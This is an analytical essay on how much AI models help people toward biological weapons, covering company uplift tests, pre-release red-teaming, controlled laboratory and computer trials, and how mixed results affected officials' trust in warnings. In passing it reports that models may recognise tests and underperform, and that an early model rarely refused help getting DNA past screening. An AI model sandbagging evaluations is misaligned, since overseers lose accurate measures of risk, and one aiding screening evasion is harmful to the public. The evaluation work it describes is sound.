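Experts also planned attacks with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2, which means the model saved an expert significant time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4. The scale includes a comparison with textbooks and the web, but the experts estimated what those sources would have offered rather than working without the model.

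The experts found that the model guessed doses and made errors of scale as large as tenfold. It also tended to understate practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew how to challenge its advice were more likely to catch the errors, while others carried them forward. A model may therefore be much more useful to an expert than to a novice.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2, because the model had few new ideas and poor strategic judgment. The company had found the same decision "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

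The newest model, Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from its system card for an exercise that gave teams 16 hours for a difficult research task. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another. Graders estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken 15 working days. The participants' answers and the graders' estimate are opinions, because no team tried the task without the model. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, and Mowshowitz agreed.

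OpenAI rated its newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, as High for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Some of OpenAI's tests require more than recalling published knowledge. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. Seven academics supplied 21 experimental results for this test that they had not yet shared publicly.

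A good score would be evidence that a model can reason about biology, not only repeat what others have written. But there are only 21 results, and if each were a simple yes or no, a model that guessed would get 15 or more right about one time in 25. In another test, the model had to carry out laboratory work on harmless organisms, but only in a simulation, where physical accidents such as spills can't happen.

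According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, AI models provide large gains in information, and scores on many tests of it have reached their ceiling. The gains across the whole process of making and using a weapon, however, are low and uncertain, and have not risen steadily from one model to the next.

### Who sets and marks the tests

Most leading developers run their own biosecurity tests and keep them private, according to *BioTIER* (2026), which proposes a public alternative. They have good reason to keep the questions secret, but they also choose the tests, decide which scores are worrying and make the final judgment. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had not explained what result would have put Mythos 5.2 over the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says the company updated that threshold during the year. Revising a threshold can be an honest response to better evidence,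 but a company that does so as its models approach the threshold should expect outsiders to examine its judgment. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines that judgment using public evidence and notes that it depends on labor-intensive tests.

Test scores can also understate a model's ability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that a model may recognise a test and underperform. Refusals cause a similar problem, which testers try to limit by using versions with the safeguards removed, but Anthropic found that even these occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology.

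Few outside organisations test AI models. One is SecureBio, which helped build the virology test and tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reported no distinct jump in biological ability over earlier models. Its most consequential finding was that an early version of the model rarely refused requests to help get DNA past screening when the testers switched off the separate filters that block dangerous biology. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a version that refused every such request. The testers received access on 26 October and delivered their final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

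## Controlled trials of whether AI helps people do biology

A controlled trial measures uplift directly by comparing people who have AI with similar people who do not. In the largest laboratory trial, held in the summer of 2025, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the main tasks than novices with only the internet. In another study, novices answering biology questions at a computer did several times better with AI. Trained biologists have taken part in written planning exercises, but no public trial appears to have compared their laboratory work with and without AI.

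### Why the comparison group matters

Signature Science, a company that designs these trials, quotes a RAND-led paper that defines them as studies that "measure AI effects on human performance relative to a status quo" (Signature Science, 2026), so the result depends on the status quo as much as on the AI.

In the 2025 laboratory trial, 53 of 77 novices with AI learned to keep human cells alive and growing, as did 42 of 76 novices with only the internet. At the second group's rate, about 43 of the 77 would probably have succeeded without AI. The work takes sterile technique and a practised eye, which biologists usually learn from a mentor, so the AI group's result would have looked alarming without this comparison.

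Researchers should assign access to the AI at random. If participants choose their own group, the most motivated may all choose the same one, and researchers can't then separate the effect of AI from the effect of motivation. Researchers also have to decide what the comparison group may use. The 2025 trial blocked even the AI summaries that search engines now place above their results. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. Both choices make AI look more useful than it would compared with an ordinary 2026 search engine.

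### The planning studies of January 2024

RAND and OpenAI published early controlled studies in January 2024. RAND asked 36 people to plan a biological attack, some with one of two chatbots and some with only the internet. One chatbot slightly lowered the plans' scores and the other slightly raised them, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used public models, which hindered them by refusing some requests.

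OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and let some people in each group use GPT-4. Biologists with the model scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

These studies are now mostly of historical interest because they tested models several generations behind today's, and their groups were so small that they could easily have missed a modest benefit. OpenAI's results were weak evidence that experts gain more from AI than students do, and later laboratory trials have not tested this.

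### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the 2025 trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

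All 153 participants first had four hours of training in how to use AI. Then 77 of them, chosen at random, had access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group could message anyone for help.

The five tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The materials were harmless and the tasks did not build on one another, so completing all five would not have produced anything dangerous. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

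The researchers registered in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, provided part of the money and had a representative on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

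The counts for individual tasks below follow from the published ratios and differences.

| Task | Succeeded with AI (of 77) | Succeeded with internet only (of 76) | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 63 | 59 | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Growing human cells | 53 | 42 | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 12 | 14 | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 | 9 | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
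| Measuring an amount of RNA | 8 | 5 | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |

### What four against five can show

The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. For the core tasks it is

(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 0.0519 ÷ 0.0658 ≈ 0.79.

People in the AI group were 21 per cent less likely to finish, but two more successes would have given that group the higher completion rate.

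The 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.24 to 2.62, is roughly the range of true ratios that fit the result reasonably well. At the low end, AI would cut the success rate by about three quarters, perhaps by misleading people, and at the high end it would multiply the rate by more than two and a half. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI, then among 77 people using it, about 1 would succeed at the low end and 13 at the high end. The trial therefore can't rule out that AI halves the success rate or that it doubles it.

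A textbook approximation shows why the interval is so wide. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65.

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives about 1.28. The interval runs from 0.79 ÷ e^1.28 to 0.79 × e^1.28, or about 0.22 to 2.83. Hong and colleagues used a more exact method, which gave slightly narrower limits. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from 1/4 and 1/5, the terms for the few people who succeeded. With ten times as many people and the same success rates, the interval would have been about 0.53 to 1.18, which would exclude a doubling.

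The researchers chose the number of participants expecting about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Far fewer did, which left the trial with only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A standard calculation suggests that a trial would need roughly 320 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of such a low success rate.

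Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues give the forecast as 12 per cent success without AI and 27 per cent with it. The trial contradicts the second figure, since 4 successes out of 77 with AI is hard to reconcile with a true rate much above 13 per cent. It does not contradict the forecast ratio between the two rates, 2.25, which is inside the interval.

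An earlier pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, had even less chance of finding an effect. Ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make a common bacterium produce a precursor of insulin. Five had the internet and an OpenAI reasoning model, and the other five had only the internet. The results favoured the AI group but were not statistically significant. With groups this small, even four successes against one would have been inconclusive, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in AI's favour about one time in ten.

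### Signs of a modest benefit

The strongest result for AI in the Active Site trial was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 6 per cent of the time, just short of the usual standard for significance. The trial had five tasks, and if AI helped with none of them, at least one would still show a result this strong about a quarter of the time.

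Two other findings make it more likely that AI helped. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without it, a statistically significant difference. However, excluding people who dropped out can undo the balance that random assignment created, because people may have left the two groups for different reasons.

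Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. It assumes that AI's effects on the tasks are related but not identical, so the result for one task helps to estimate the others. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 per cent credible interval), and an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all.

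This interval happens to have the same upper limit as the one for the core tasks. The pooled figure deserves less weight than the result the researchers had planned to report, because it describes a typical single task and they chose the analysis after the trial. It is still the best available estimate of how much the AI models of mid-2025 helped novices in a laboratory. It suggests a modest benefit and makes a tripling unlikely.

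People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 recorded steps, more people reached the step with AI than without it. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the steps come in order and a group that starts ahead tends to stay ahead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a positive trend but no statistically significant advantage on the core tasks.

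Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second week and the last, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it increasingly thought it would have helped. Those who used AI most were not significantly more successful at growing cells. In the AI group, 40 per cent never showed a model a photograph of their work.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways, because participants had about 156 hours each, worked alone and could not ask an expert, while an attacker might have years and accomplices.

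### Bad advice as well as unskilled hands

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) complicates the view that tacit knowledge protects against attacks by novices, which the low success rates had seemed to support. It reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of participants' chats and notebooks from the DNA task, in which people had to choose the right pieces and method before they began the laboratory work.

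Of the 77 people in the AI group, only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those, or 41 per cent, completed the task. Of the other 48, 17 never requested materials, 27 used the wrong pieces and 4 used the wrong method. The original data had suggested that 56 people chose correctly, so clumsy laboratory work seemed to explain most of the failures. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, of which only some were right, and then used the wrong ones.

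The AI models of the time often gave wrong advice on these choices. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make the same mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41 per cent had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who got the plan right may also have been the most capable in the laboratory.

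The reanalysis shows that lack of skill was not the only obstacle. It cannot show that novices would do better with a current model, because no one has compared novices using one with a new internet group. Better advice might only let more people reach the steps where they fail for lack of manual skill.

### Novices at a computer

AI made a much bigger difference when novices only had to answer questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, typically each did one longer computer task, either with AI or with only the internet.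 They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. Their accuracy was just over 17 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent without AI, or roughly three and a half times as high. This is a large improvement, but people with AI still got most of the answers wrong. The headline figure, which describes them as 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

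On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without it, while expert virologists had scored 22 per cent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison favours the novices if they took longer. Most of the written results also come from the same ten people, so they are better evidence of how much AI helped those people than of how much it would help other novices.

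The exception was a long virology design task, on which people with AI scored 53 per cent and people without it 58 per cent, not a significant difference. Every participant had received the main scientific paper on the subject, which Zhang and colleagues think made the task one of interpreting information rather than finding it. If so, much of AI's advantage on the other tasks may have come from finding the right information. But this explanation is uncertain, because some AI models refused to help with the task and the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions.

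Nearly 90 per cent of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. They were also overconfident, scoring only about 45 per cent on answers they said they were completely certain of. This does little harm in a questionnaire, but in a laboratory it could lead to weeks of work on the wrong plan.

### Biologists with doctorates

AI companies have run few such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for six other developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans.

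Anthropic later tested biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, describes giving them 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The marking scheme included 18 critical failures, any one of which would stop the procedure from working.

| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical failures |
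|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 attempts | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better procedures than a comparison group that had only the internet, but that group had just six people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Biologists with Opus 4.6 did worse than those with its predecessor, Opus 4.5. This may reflect chance or different conditions, since the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

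None of the procedures would have worked. The best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable. Anthropic also cautioned that a large gap would remain between even a perfect written procedure and carrying it out.

In a second exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial too, but all ten biologists had the model, so the graders had to estimate what it contributed.

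### Where the results clash

The Active Site trial and the computer study reached different results on how much AI helps novices, probably because their tasks differed. Novices can copy a correct answer from a chatbot without understanding it, but they have to grow the cells themselves. The age of the models does not explain the difference, because both studies used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

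Written trials may therefore measure the AI more than the person. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the best AI model alone outscored novices with AI on most of the tests, and Mythos Preview did slightly better alone than with a biologist. A written trial is still better than a benchmark for finding out whether people can get useful answers from a model, but neither tests laboratory work.

The user's expertise may matter as much as the task. Anthropic's specialists in dangerous biology could consistently construct largely feasible plans for catastrophes, while the biologists without that background could not, even with AI. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer, whereas novices often cannot. If that is right, a trial with novices could show almost no uplift from a model that greatly helps a trained team. Anthropic judged that Mythos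 5 without safeguards could greatly help such a team.

Evidence on how much AI helps experts in the laboratory is indirect. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a standard laboratory procedure over several rounds of experiments. This work shows that a model can contribute useful ideas to laboratory work, but it doesn't show how much better experts do with the model than without it.

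A trial of experts would need fewer participants to detect a difference, because people who already know how to grow cells would succeed more often. If half succeeded without AI and three quarters with it, about 55 people in each group would probably be enough. But experts are harder to recruit, and a trial that resembled dangerous work more closely would need tighter security.

Laboratory trials also go out of date quickly. METR notes that such in-depth studies often do not fit into companies' release cycles. Active Site's results appeared about six months after the last session. A trial with the 640 novices needed to detect a doubling would be more than four times as large as Active Site's, and newer models would probably have replaced the ones its participants used by the time its results appeared.

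## What mixed results did to the credibility of the warnings

In 2023, briefers warned officials that chatbots might soon help people make biological weapons, but the officials later had reasons to doubt it. Two early trials found no significant benefit from AI, and in February 2026 the largest laboratory trial found none on its main measure. No published survey appears to have examined whether officials came to trust the briefers less. Officials' letters, policies and public statements suggest that the mixed results did little harm to the briefers' credibility, but most of these documents are about DNA screening, which an official could support without believing the claims about chatbots.

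### Casagrande's early result and RAND's final one

On 6 December 2023 Casagrande told senators about a RAND exercise that his company had helped run. He said that groups with a chatbot had planned the operational side of a biological attack "significantly better" than groups with only the internet. He called the finding preliminary because there were few groups. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) gave the final results the next month. Judges had scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). These are the averages for the 12 main teams, eight of which had a chatbot.

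| Part of the plan | Internet only | With a chatbot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4.13 | 3.38 | 0.37 |
| Operations | 3.06 | 3.38 | 0.41 |
| Both combined | 3.52 | 3.30 | 0.64 |

The p-value is how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if chatbots made no difference. For operations it is about 0.41, and the usual threshold for significance is 0.05. Teams with the better of the two chatbots scored 0.88 points higher on operations than teams without one, but the p-value was still 0.14. Comparing each of those teams with the internet-only team that had the same scenario lowers it only to about 0.10.

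The published figures do not support what Casagrande told the senators. The difference was not significant in the combined score or in operations alone. Mouton and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Two of the eight judges were affiliated with Casagrande's company, and he may have seen scores from before the judges met to discuss the plans. That discussion lowered the average by more than half a point.

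RAND then overstated the result in the other direction. Walsh (2024) quotes RAND's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor, and objects that the exercise tested only planning. Elsewhere in the report, Mouton and colleagues wrote more carefully that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". They estimated that the exercise could have detected a difference of about one point on the nine-point scale, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

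RAND's head had warned Congress about AI-designed pathogens, and its staff had helped with the 2023 executive order. RAND gave officials some reason to trust its later work when it published a result that weakened the warning. It is unclear whether the senators who heard Casagrande in December saw the final figures.

### Checking Amodei's forecast

Amodei's two-to-three-year forecast came due between July 2025 and July 2026. He had written that, without safeguards, there was a "substantial risk" that AI models would be able to supply all the missing knowledge for a large-scale biological attack. Some news reports simplified this. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported that he feared AI could be used to create dangerous viruses "in as little as two years", a sentence that omits the later date and the condition about safeguards. Fox News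 kept his remark about how unreliable the models of 2023 still were.

The written forecast was about what knowledge models without safeguards would contain, though someone who read only the short version might have expected new weapons by 2025. The leading companies added safeguards, so the best evidence about the forecast comes from tests in which researchers switched them off.

These tests show that Amodei was right about the direction AI capabilities were heading. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored nearly all the virologists it was compared with, and by September 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with only basic training make a known type of biological weapon.

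But there is no public evidence that models can fill in "all the missing pieces". In Active Site's laboratory trial, which ended just after the forecast's earlier date, most novices with AI never had a workable plan for the DNA task, partly because the models gave bad advice. In 2026, biologists with doctorates used Claude Mythos Preview to write laboratory procedures, and none of the procedures would have worked. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) quotes Steph Guerra, lead author on an August 2026 RAND report, as saying that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

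Whether this counts against Amodei depends on what he meant by a substantial risk. If he meant 20 per cent, models were always more likely than not to fall short by 2026. If he meant 80 per cent, he was probably too confident. He gave no figure, so nobody can score the forecast properly.

The lack of any publicly known large attack with AI's help is weak evidence about whether the danger has risen. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which 36, or about one in 5,800, used a biological weapon. The median number of deaths was zero. With attacks this rare, several quiet years would be unsurprising even if the danger had risen a good deal.

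Amodei still has an audience. According to Panjabi, he urged the United Nations Security Council in autumn 2026 to back a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. An invitation to speak doesn't prove that the council believes him, but it is hardly a sign that he has been discredited.

### Reactions to the 2026 results

Someone who saw only the main result of Active Site's trial could reasonably conclude that AI did not help. The three common replies are that the range of uncertainty was too wide, that the models were old, and that the researchers tested the wrong people.

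The first reply is correct, because the result is compatible with AI either halving or doubling the success rate. Active Site claimed only "some confidence there was not a large effect".

The point about old models is also fair, and it weakens a null result (one with no statistically significant difference) more than a positive one. If AI had clearly helped novices in 2025, newer models would probably help them at least as much, whereas a failure to help in 2025 may not last. However, if someone answers every disappointing trial by pointing to the next model, no trial can refute their claim.

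Those who say the researchers tested the wrong people argue that experts will benefit first, because they can ask precise questions and spot wrong answers. Past attackers have also included trained scientists. The FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a researcher at an Army laboratory. The best argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would carry out a mass killing if able to. Among 300 million people that makes 300, but among 200,000 biologists with doctorates the expected number is 0.2. Even a little help for novices could then matter a great deal, if it were enough for some of them to succeed.

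The only measured change of opinion comes from Parry and colleagues, who surveyed superforecasters and specialists, not officials. They asked how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that would result in at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, after learning the trial's results, 26 of 65 respondents lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, so the trial may not explain the whole change.

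Most of these people had expected AI to help much more than it did. They adjusted their views only slightly in response, and few seem to have concluded that the danger was imaginary. A researcher who worked on the trial wrote for METR that the risk was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmark scores, but that no single trial should settle the matter.

The computer study that Zhang and colleagues published the same month met the opposite objection. It found that novices with AI answered biology questions far more accurately than those without it. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* argued that the study's main claim "outpaces its evidence", because only the long virology task plausibly involved dangerous knowledge. That was the only task on which people with AI did no better than people without it.

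*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) concludes from the two studies together that knowledge barriers are falling faster than physical ones. It also describes a case that neither study covers, in which a novice has AI design an experiment and gets trained staff or an automated laboratory to carry it out. The novice's lack of skill at the bench, which held back many people in Active Site's trial, would then hardly matter.

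### The sceptics' case and the replies

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) made the fullest early statement of the sceptics' case in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They argued that a biological attack is a chain of steps, from forming the intention to making, testing and releasing the agent, and that easier access to information helps mainly with the early ones. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide had the skills and materials for the later steps.

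Peppin and colleagues examined four studies of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. One, the MIT classroom exercise, did not compare chatbots with the internet. The other three, all of which involved Casagrande's company, found no statistically significant benefit. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, and they wanted policymakers to pay more attention to AI built specifically for biology. Jassi Pannu made a similar request to Congress a year later.

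The weakest step in Peppin and co-authors' argument was to go from findings of "no significant benefit" to the conclusion that there was no meaningful increase in risk. The trials were too small to rule out a modest benefit. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which reports one of the three studies, discusses the limits of statistical significance as a measure of risk. In another of the three, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without publishing whether it was statistically significant. Several of Peppin's co-authors worked for Cohere or Mistral, AI developers that could benefit from lighter rules, although their paper lists these affiliations.

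A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued from history that the use of biological weapons was unlikely to increase in the next few years. Nothing public has contradicted it so far. But history is a weaker guide if attacks have been rare because would-be attackers lacked knowledge, and AI is now giving it to them.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey replied that faith in tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined attacker can do difficult laboratory work. It is a limited guide to biology, because chemicals do not have to be kept alive, and one success does not show how many others tried and failed.

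Active Site's results came out seven weeks later and seemed to favour the sceptics, since so few novices succeeded with or without AI. But the later analysis of participants' notebooks gave Brent and McKelvey some support, because it traced many failures to mistakes that better advice could have prevented.

### Why a sceptic signed the June 2026 letter

Sayash Kapoor, one of Peppin's co-authors, signed the open letter asking Congress to make DNA screening compulsory. He does not appear to have published his reasons, but his signature is consistent with the paper, because screening guards one of the physical steps the paper stressed.

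The wording also made it easy for a sceptic to sign, since the letter acknowledged the mixed evidence and did not rest the case for screening on AI. Another signatory, Ben Brooks, called screening "an important and tractable issue", according to Berkman Klein, and a person can hold that view without thinking chatbots are dangerous. Kapoor's signature is therefore not evidence that the claims about uplift had convinced him.

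Press coverage was less careful. Quiroz-Gutierrez began the Fortune story by describing a threat that the companies' "own technology has helped create", which is more than the letter claimed.

### What officials' documents suggest

At least one official body publicly doubted the warnings. In January 2024, the month of RAND's final report, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon, because they offered nothing that wasn't already on the internet. Peppin and colleagues quote the passage. In June 2026 the commission's newsletter promoted the open letter (NSCEB (2026)). The commission may have become more worried about AI, or it may just have thought screening worthwhile.

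Other officials kept acting on the warning. In April 2024, three months after two null results, the Homeland Security report found that AI could lower barriers for attackers. The White House published its stricter screening policy nine months after Active Site's results.

Senator Jon Ossoff seems to have given more weight to the more alarming part of the open letter. In his letter to the White House science office, he quoted the signatories' sentence about "a real possibility" that knowledge barriers would erode, but not the sentence just before it about the mixed evidence (Ossoff, 2026). He also wrote that AI "is now capable of developing synthetic nucleic acid", though someone still has to make the DNA after AI designs the sequence.

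Apart from the biotechnology commission's early statement, there is little sign that officials cited the null results as a reason to do less. At least some probably would have if they had lost faith in the briefers. Some officials may never have read the trials, and others had reasons to support screening that were unrelated to AI.

There is even less evidence about how the mixed results affected the credibility of warnings about AI risk in general. No official appears to have publicly argued that weak evidence on biology was a reason to doubt warnings about loss of control. The White House accord that AI companies signed in autumn 2026 covers biosecurity among other risks, but it followed a year of hacking incidents, which probably did more than any biology trial to shape officials' views of the companies' warnings.

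### How briefers can stay credible

Briefers cannot know how later trials will turn out, but dating every claim helps keep a disappointing result from discrediting them. Mouton and colleagues limited their main finding to the models of summer 2023, and Active Site called its trial a "snapshot" of mid-2025. Both findings remain valid descriptions of those models. The conclusion that Walsh criticised had no date, so any later improvement in AI could make it false.

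Because trial results go out of date, the METR post proposes running a large trial about every six months. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to building a leading biology benchmark, and the post describes skilled staff as scarcer than money.

Numbers convey uncertainty better than adjectives do. Casagrande warned senators that his finding was preliminary, but "significantly better" gave them no idea how large the difference was. If he had given the point difference between the groups and said that there were only about a dozen teams, they could have seen how fragile the finding was and noticed when the final figure differed. Amodei could have given a percentage for his "substantial risk", as Parry's forecasters did for theirs.

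Forecasters are also more credible when they say in advance what would change their assessment. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. The median forecast probability of a major outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. Amodei could have told senators in 2023 that he would consider his forecast wrong if, by July 2026, novices using a model without safeguards did no better in the laboratory than novices with a search engine.

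Governments can also decide on their responses in advance. Panjabi agrees with Bill Gates that AI crossed a dangerous threshold in 2026, but says nothing followed because nobody had decided beforehand what should happen when it did. The METR post makes a related point to AI companies, which need safeguards ready before a trial shows they are necessary.

Disclosing interests helps officials judge when to seek a second opinion, though it does not remove bias. Casagrande told senators that AI developers were his clients and that his team had worked on the RAND exercise. Mouton and colleagues disclosed the judges' affiliations, though only in a note at the back. Because the early studies named Casagrande's company, Peppin and colleagues could point out how much of the evidence depended on it. Active Site named its funders, which included the AI companies' industry body as well as Sentinel Bio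 and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation.

Anyone who gives officials an early result should also send them the final one. For the RAND exercise, a one-page letter to the senators in January 2024 would have been enough.

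## Why biological weapons drew attention before loss of control

Biological weapons got their own rules before loss of control did, and the best-supported reason is that biosecurity specialists had a remedy ready when the US government suddenly wanted an AI policy in 2023. This explains the government's actions better than it explains what officials were discussing, because prominent scientists were already warning about loss of control that spring.

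### Was biology first?

Jason Matheny of RAND warned senators about AI-designed pathogens two weeks before the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a pause in giant AI experiments. In May, AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. British legislators still take notice when they see who signed the statement, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025). The letter and the statement probably reached far more people than Matheny's warning.

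Loss of control also came up in the Senate, and Senator Blumenthal evidently did not find it too strange to discuss. Hendrix's transcript of Amodei's July hearing shows that Blumenthal wanted a new regulator to pay for research into countermeasures against "autonomous, out of control scenarios". Stuart Russell joked that humanity had treated Alan Turing's 1951 warning about machines taking control like an email from approaching aliens, and had sent an out-of-office reply. Blumenthal took up the joke and said that "we have to be back in the office to answer that email".

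Even in government action, biology's lead over loss of control was narrower than it looks. Under President Biden's order of October 2023, developers had to report test results on self-replication as well as on biological weapons. But biology was the first of the two dangers to get measures of its own, and the only one whose measures lasted. The order commissioned special studies only for biology, and its DNA screening condition outlasted the reporting requirement.

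### Problems, solutions and politics

The American political scientist John Kingdon gave an influential account of why governments take up some problems and leave others alone. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three streams that run largely independently of one another:

- **Problems:** a disaster, a worrying statistic or a failing programme convinces officials that they should do something about a condition they had tolerated.
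- **Policies:** specialists develop proposals, often for years before anyone in power wants them. A proposal is more likely to survive if it is workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who must approve it.
- **Politics:** elections, the public mood and organised interests change what leaders are willing to do.

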